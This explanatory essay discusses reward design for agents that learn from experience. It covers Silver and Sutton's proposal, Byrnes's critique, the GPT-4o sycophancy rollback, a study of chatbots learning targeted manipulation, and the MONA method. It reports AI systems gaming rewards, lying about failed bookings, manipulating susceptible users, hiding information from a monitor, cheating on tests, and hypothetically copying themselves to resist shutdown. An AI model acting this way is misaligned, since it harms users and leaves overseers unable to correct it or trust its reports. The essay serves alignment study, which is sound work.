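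Heylighen concludes from these differences that people needn't fear AI systems will want to dominate, because the systems lack an animal's drive to survive and compete, and are selected for usefulness. Language models also absorb human values from what people write. But a system without that drive could still resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. It could also learn what people value without acting on it, as when o3 tampered with a timer although it could say that users wouldn't want this.

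Humans are still the best example of learners that care about people who can do nothing for them. If reward learning did produce that concern, a machine might in principle acquire it too. But nobody has a complete list of human rewards, and Byrnes notes that people's innate drives vary in strength and that extremes in either direction cause serious psychological problems. He sees no way to find the right strengths for a machine's drives without experiments, and no test environment that would match the real world exactly. After such tests, a system might have compassion for other AI systems but none for people.

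## Can users correct a metric while the system learns from it?

A designer doesn't need to get the reward right on the first attempt if people can correct it while the system is learning. Silver and Sutton base their proposal on this idea. Agents would learn from measurements of the world, while users correct how much each measurement counts.

### Rewards from consequences

When developers train a chatbot on human judgements, raters usually score an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. A dietitian might approve a meal plan that nobody can stick to, or reject an odd one that would have worked. They argue that prejudgement limits what a system can learn, because the system gets no reward for a good strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Raters can also pass on the errors of their time. In Silver and Sutton's example, an agent that learned from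 experts 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved beyond such beliefs by running experiments.

A grounded reward measures what happens after the system acts. A language tutor could use exam results, an agent trying to reduce global warming could use carbon dioxide levels, and one looking for stronger materials could use tensile strength in a simulator. People can also provide grounded rewards by reporting what they experience, such as how good a cake tasted, how tired they feel after exercise or how much their head still hurts. Rating a cake from its recipe would not be grounded, because the reader can only guess how good the cake will be.

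Human ratings may limit a system less than Silver and Sutton suggest, because raters can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Their argument is strongest for things like training plans and medicines, whose merit shows only when people use them. Measuring outcomes is clearly worthwhile in those cases, if someone measures the right ones.

### Two levels of learning

A system that maximised a single measurement would be hard to steer towards whatever its user wanted. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a neural network to calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and environment. If the user asks for help with Spanish, the network might base the reward on her exam results, instead of the heart rate, sleep and steps it would use for fitness. The system then adjusts the network using her feedback, such as how satisfied she is.

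They describe this as optimisation at two levels. If w stands for the network's adjustable numbers, one way to write it is:

- lower level: find the policy that earns the highest return under the reward that w defines
- upper level: choose w so that this policy gets the best feedback from the user

For example, suppose the fitness assistant's reward is the extra steps per day, in thousands, plus w times the extra hours of sleep. Evening runs add 3,000 steps but reduce sleep by half an hour. Morning walks add 2,000 steps and 0.2 hours of sleep. If w is 1, the runs score 2.5 and the walks 2.2, so the assistant learns to suggest runs. The user gets tired and gives low ratings, which raise w to 2. The runs now score 2.0 and the walks 2.4, so the assistant switches to morning walks. Any weight above about 1.43 would have the same effect.

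The user gave only a few ratings, while the assistant learned from every reading from her watch. This is why Silver and Sutton think a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

In a footnote, they also describe the scheme as one in which user feedback is the agent's only real objective and the measured reward is a tool the agent builds to obtain it. The difference matters if the agent can influence the feedback. An assistant that pursues good ratings has a direct reason to get them by any means, whereas one that pursues steps and sleep has a reason to influence the ratings only if it plans far enough ahead to account for their effect on its reward.

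Silver and Sutton expect users to catch many mistakes in time. If a system started making paperclips without limit, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when somebody exploits a loophole. As with human goals, they add, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

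### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents. Like Silver and Sutton, he expects the most powerful future systems to be such agents, but he thinks their plan would fail. Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) first describes how an assistant could improve its measurements in ways the user wouldn't want. An assistant rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. It could increase her recorded sleep by drugging her. If she wanted to learn Spanish over five years, a very capable assistant could copy itself to earn or steal money, then spend it on tutors or on bribing the examiner.

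Adding feedback gives the system something else to exploit. On a podcast, Silver suggested that a system could notice people's distress and change course before it paved over the world with paperclips, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replied that ratings and signs of distress are measurements too, so a system could raise its score by forcing people to give good ratings or by changing people so that they show less distress.

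He then considers the two levels, picturing a small learning process that uses presses of "good" and "bad" buttons to set the weights on perhaps a hundred measurements. He calls the set of possible rewards a "snake pit". If every combination of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing between them won't help.

Suppose the assistant in the fitness example has two more options. Putting the watch on a paint shaker adds 50,000 steps, and slipping the user a sedative adds six hours of sleep but costs 3,000 steps. Morning walks beat the shaker only if the weight w is above 240. At a weight of 240, the walks score 50 and the sedative scores 1,437. No weight makes the walks the best option, so the user can't get the assistant to suggest them by correcting the weight.

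However, Silver and Sutton's network could do more than set weights. Because it also takes the assistant's interactions with the user as input, it could learn to give no reward for steps recorded while she was asleep, or to penalise drugging her. Byrnes expects each repair to leave another loophole, and he invites people to write down a reward function so he can explain how to game it. His challenge doesn't prove that he is right, and neither does the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, since a reward that can be hacked may never cause harm.

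Byrnes expects the usual trial and error with rewards to keep working for quite a while and make a lot of money, then fail abruptly. An agent that plans well enough will foresee that its developers might switch it off or edit it, and can prepare for this like any other obstacle. It might hide its intentions while copying itself to other computers. Clumsy early attempts could warn developers, but Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible signs and think they had solved the problem.

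### What the reply assumes

Some of these failures require much more ability than others. An assistant that can control where the watch goes might find the paint-shaker trick by trial and error. Bribing an examiner takes money and some understanding of people. An agent that plans around a shutdown has to understand its own situation and predict what its developers will do.

Byrnes also expects these agents to be indifferent to whether their users live or die, because of how they learn. Language models begin by imitating human text, so he treats a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that the kindness is sincere. He doesn't apply this reasoning to agents whose behaviour comes wholly or almost wholly from reinforcement learning. Such an agent could learn what its user wants merely as a useful fact, and it would lack the inborn social drives that make most people care.

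Silver and Sutton say that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, which would still allow them to start with human data. One of their main examples, AlphaProof, combined a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains. A fitness assistant built the same way would start with some habits from human text. Nobody knows how many of those habits would survive years of training on other rewards. Even if they all survived, the assistant could still learn the paint-shaker trick, because a friendly system can also learn from a faulty count.

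A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that reward hacking harms a system's abilities as well as its alignment. A system that earns reward for research papers that look impressive but are worthless won't become a good researcher. Developers might therefore have to solve much of the reward hacking problem before they could build anything dangerous.

Byrnes replied that people can wait before giving the reward. Suppose an owner tells an agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses a reward button only after she sees the money in her account and checks carefully. She doesn't need to understand the agent's methods, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He thinks this would work until the agent could seize the button. He doesn't think it would work for alignment research, because experts already disagree about which arguments are sound, and the agent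 would earn its reward by being convincing.

Rewarding an agent for checked results is close to what Silver and Sutton propose, and Byrnes accepts that it could produce very useful systems for a time.

Another commenter doubted that an agent would learn to coerce people, because its early attempts would fail and bring bad feedback. Byrnes answered that a chess program can learn that losing its queen is usually bad and still discover when to sacrifice it. But a chess program can lose a game to a failed sacrifice and still play millions more, whereas an assistant that threatened its user would probably not get many more attempts. Byrnes's reply is more convincing for an agent that can predict the result of a threat without trying it.

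A more sympathetic commenter suggested that Silver could treat alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, with time to improve the reward before any system could do large-scale, irreversible damage. Byrnes objects that nobody can be sure the problem has a solution until somebody finds one. His own prediction about the easier part of the problem is a reason for caution. In 2025 he called o3's dishonesty a minor fault that companies would soon correct without new ideas, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still cheating in METR's tests in 2026. It cheated openly enough that concealment doesn't explain why the problem persisted.

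Sutton's remarks about the danger have been more general. Byrnes quotes a talk in which Sutton asked why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that the preprint itself reasons about future systems from their algorithms, so people can reason about those systems' motives in the same way. Sutton told a conference in September 2025 that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

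Sutton may also disagree with Byrnes about how much control people should keep. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued at a 2023 event that granting advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. Someone with this view could regard an agent that no longer accepts correction as less of a failure than Byrnes does.

### An update that flattered its users

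Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their goal as building agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The closest evidence on whether users can correct such agents comes from chatbots whose developers used user ratings directly as a reward, without a lower level of physical measurements.

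In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. As OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

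OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People therefore corrected the error about five days after the rollout began.

But the ratings had not revealed the problem before the launch. OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because users had responded well. The correction depended on people who could look at other evidence and overrule the score. An automatic upper level that had learned from the same ratings would probably have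 favoured the update.

Silver and Sutton could reply that a thumbs-up is a poor example of grounded feedback. It usually shows that a user liked an answer, before she has found out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), similarly admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Asking users a month later might give a better signal, but a fault could then stay in place for a month in a product that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people use each week.

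The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the ratings look good. It also planned an early trial that users could choose to join to give direct feedback.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that when only a few users reward harmful answers, everyone else's ratings can fail to stop a chatbot from giving such answers. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of their tests.

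In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Susceptible users gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged them to act on the urge. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible.

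The majority's ratings don't protect the minority once the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose ordinary users rate honest advice at 0.7 and encouragement at 0.1, while susceptible users, who make up 2% of the total, rate them at 0.3 and 0.9. Honest advice for everybody gives an average rating of 0.692, and encouragement for everybody gives 0.116. Honest advice for ordinary users and encouragement for susceptible ones gives 0.704. The model can therefore harm the minority without lowering the majority's ratings, and a developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement.

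In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder for users to detect than a false claim about a booking, which they would discover at the airport.

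Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in many cases, but no version was consistently the best. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. It improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those scores overstated the gain in safety. When 2% of users were susceptible, the manipulative model scored no differently from the original on those tests, even without the extra safety training.

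Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers gave a trained model a private space to think, it almost always justified encouraging harm by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that the written reasons may not be what produced the answers.

Williams and colleagues found the same general pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but their users were simulated, and they acknowledge that one setting, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so in a commercial product. Later, real users' ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, which is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to simulated users, although OpenAI did not report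 that the model had singled out a susceptible minority.

A personal assistant would have more opportunity to exploit its user's weaknesses than most chatbots have in training. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Silver and Sutton want an assistant to follow one person's sleep, activity and diet for months. That information would help it infer both what that person needs and what they are likely to believe.

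### When correction works

Correction is most likely to work if the user can see the error and respond before it does irreversible harm, and if the system can't influence her response. A sore knee meets these conditions fairly well. The fitness user feels it the next morning, it usually heals, and an assistant would find it hard to persuade her that it doesn't hurt. But slow damage to her bones might not show for ten years. An assistant could also convince her that ordinary exhaustion was a sign of progress, and her ratings would then rise as her health got worse.

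Waiting long enough to see an error can leave a user too little time to correct it. A user can give her opinion of a training plan tonight, but it is partly a guess. Her health next spring is better evidence about the plan, but she will have trained for months by then. Grounded rewards improve feedback by measuring consequences, but the system keeps acting until those consequences appear.

The risk of waiting for a correction depends on how much the system does in the meantime. Suppose one suggestion in 10,000 causes lasting harm. An assistant that makes five suggestions a day and gets feedback from its user once a month makes about 150 before she can correct it, so the chance of lasting harm is about 1.5%. With a million users, about 15,000 suggestions a month would be expected to cause lasting harm. A system that learns a lot from little feedback saves people effort, but it also takes more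 actions between corrections.

Silver and Sutton note that physical experience takes time, as in a drug trial, and suggest that this may limit how quickly AI systems improve themselves. The delay could also give people time to notice mistakes in physical work. It offers less protection when an agent acts through computers, where it can send money or copy files in seconds.

Continuous learning does help with ordinary mistakes. Byrnes accepts that if an agent has learned the wrong goal and acts on it, the reward that follows will usually correct what it learned. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. For example, if the assistant has wrongly learned that gyms are useless, it may never suggest one, so the user has no chance to correct it.

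The last condition is the hardest to meet for a system that talks to its user every day. Developers could ask someone else to judge the results, such as a doctor the assistant never contacts. But the doctor would still depend on the assistant's records unless she examined the user herself.

### Limiting how far ahead reward reaches

Another approach is to remove the system's reason to prepare a deception in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

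reward for an action = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. Rewards for later actions don't count, which is the same as setting the discount to zero. (MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.)

Suppose the fitness assistant can raise the step count by telling the user to loosen her watch strap today and inviting her to drum along to a song tomorrow. The loose strap scores 0 by itself, but it makes the drumming score 10. Suggesting a walk scores 3 each day. With a discount of 0.9, ordinary training gives the trick a return of 9 and the walks 5.7, so it reinforces the advice about the strap. Under MONA, tomorrow's 10 doesn't count towards today's choice. If the overseer gives the walk an approval of 1 and the loose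 strap 0, the walk totals 4 and the strap 0, so training favours the walk.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

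In the second setting, a language model assessed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to record the nationality in a form the monitor missed. In the third setting, an agent in a grid world learned to obstruct a camera so that it could use blocks to score twice. MONA also prevented these tricks, without any extra ability to detect them. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about plans that take months.

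MONA doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. The chatbot therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to manipulate users with a single reply, so MONA alone wouldn't have stopped it. The system can also gain by misleading the overseer about its present action. For example, the fitness assistant might claim that a loose strap prevents a rash.

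The method also gives up much of what Silver and Sutton want from experience, because the overseer prejudges each action by approving it before seeing its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step tricks can return if the approval depends on outcomes. An agent trained with MONA can become very capable, but it won't learn a long-term plan whose merit the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, and people understood how good it was only after the game.

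Farquhar and colleagues think the present dangers are limited, so they don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They developed it for future systems whose plans people won't be able to evaluate. Byrnes finds it too restrictive, and agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most capable systems will probably need long-term goals. How much MONA reduces performance depends on the task. A fitness assistant would lose little by sticking to advice that a good trainer can understand, while an agent looking for new materials might miss the discoveries it was built to make.
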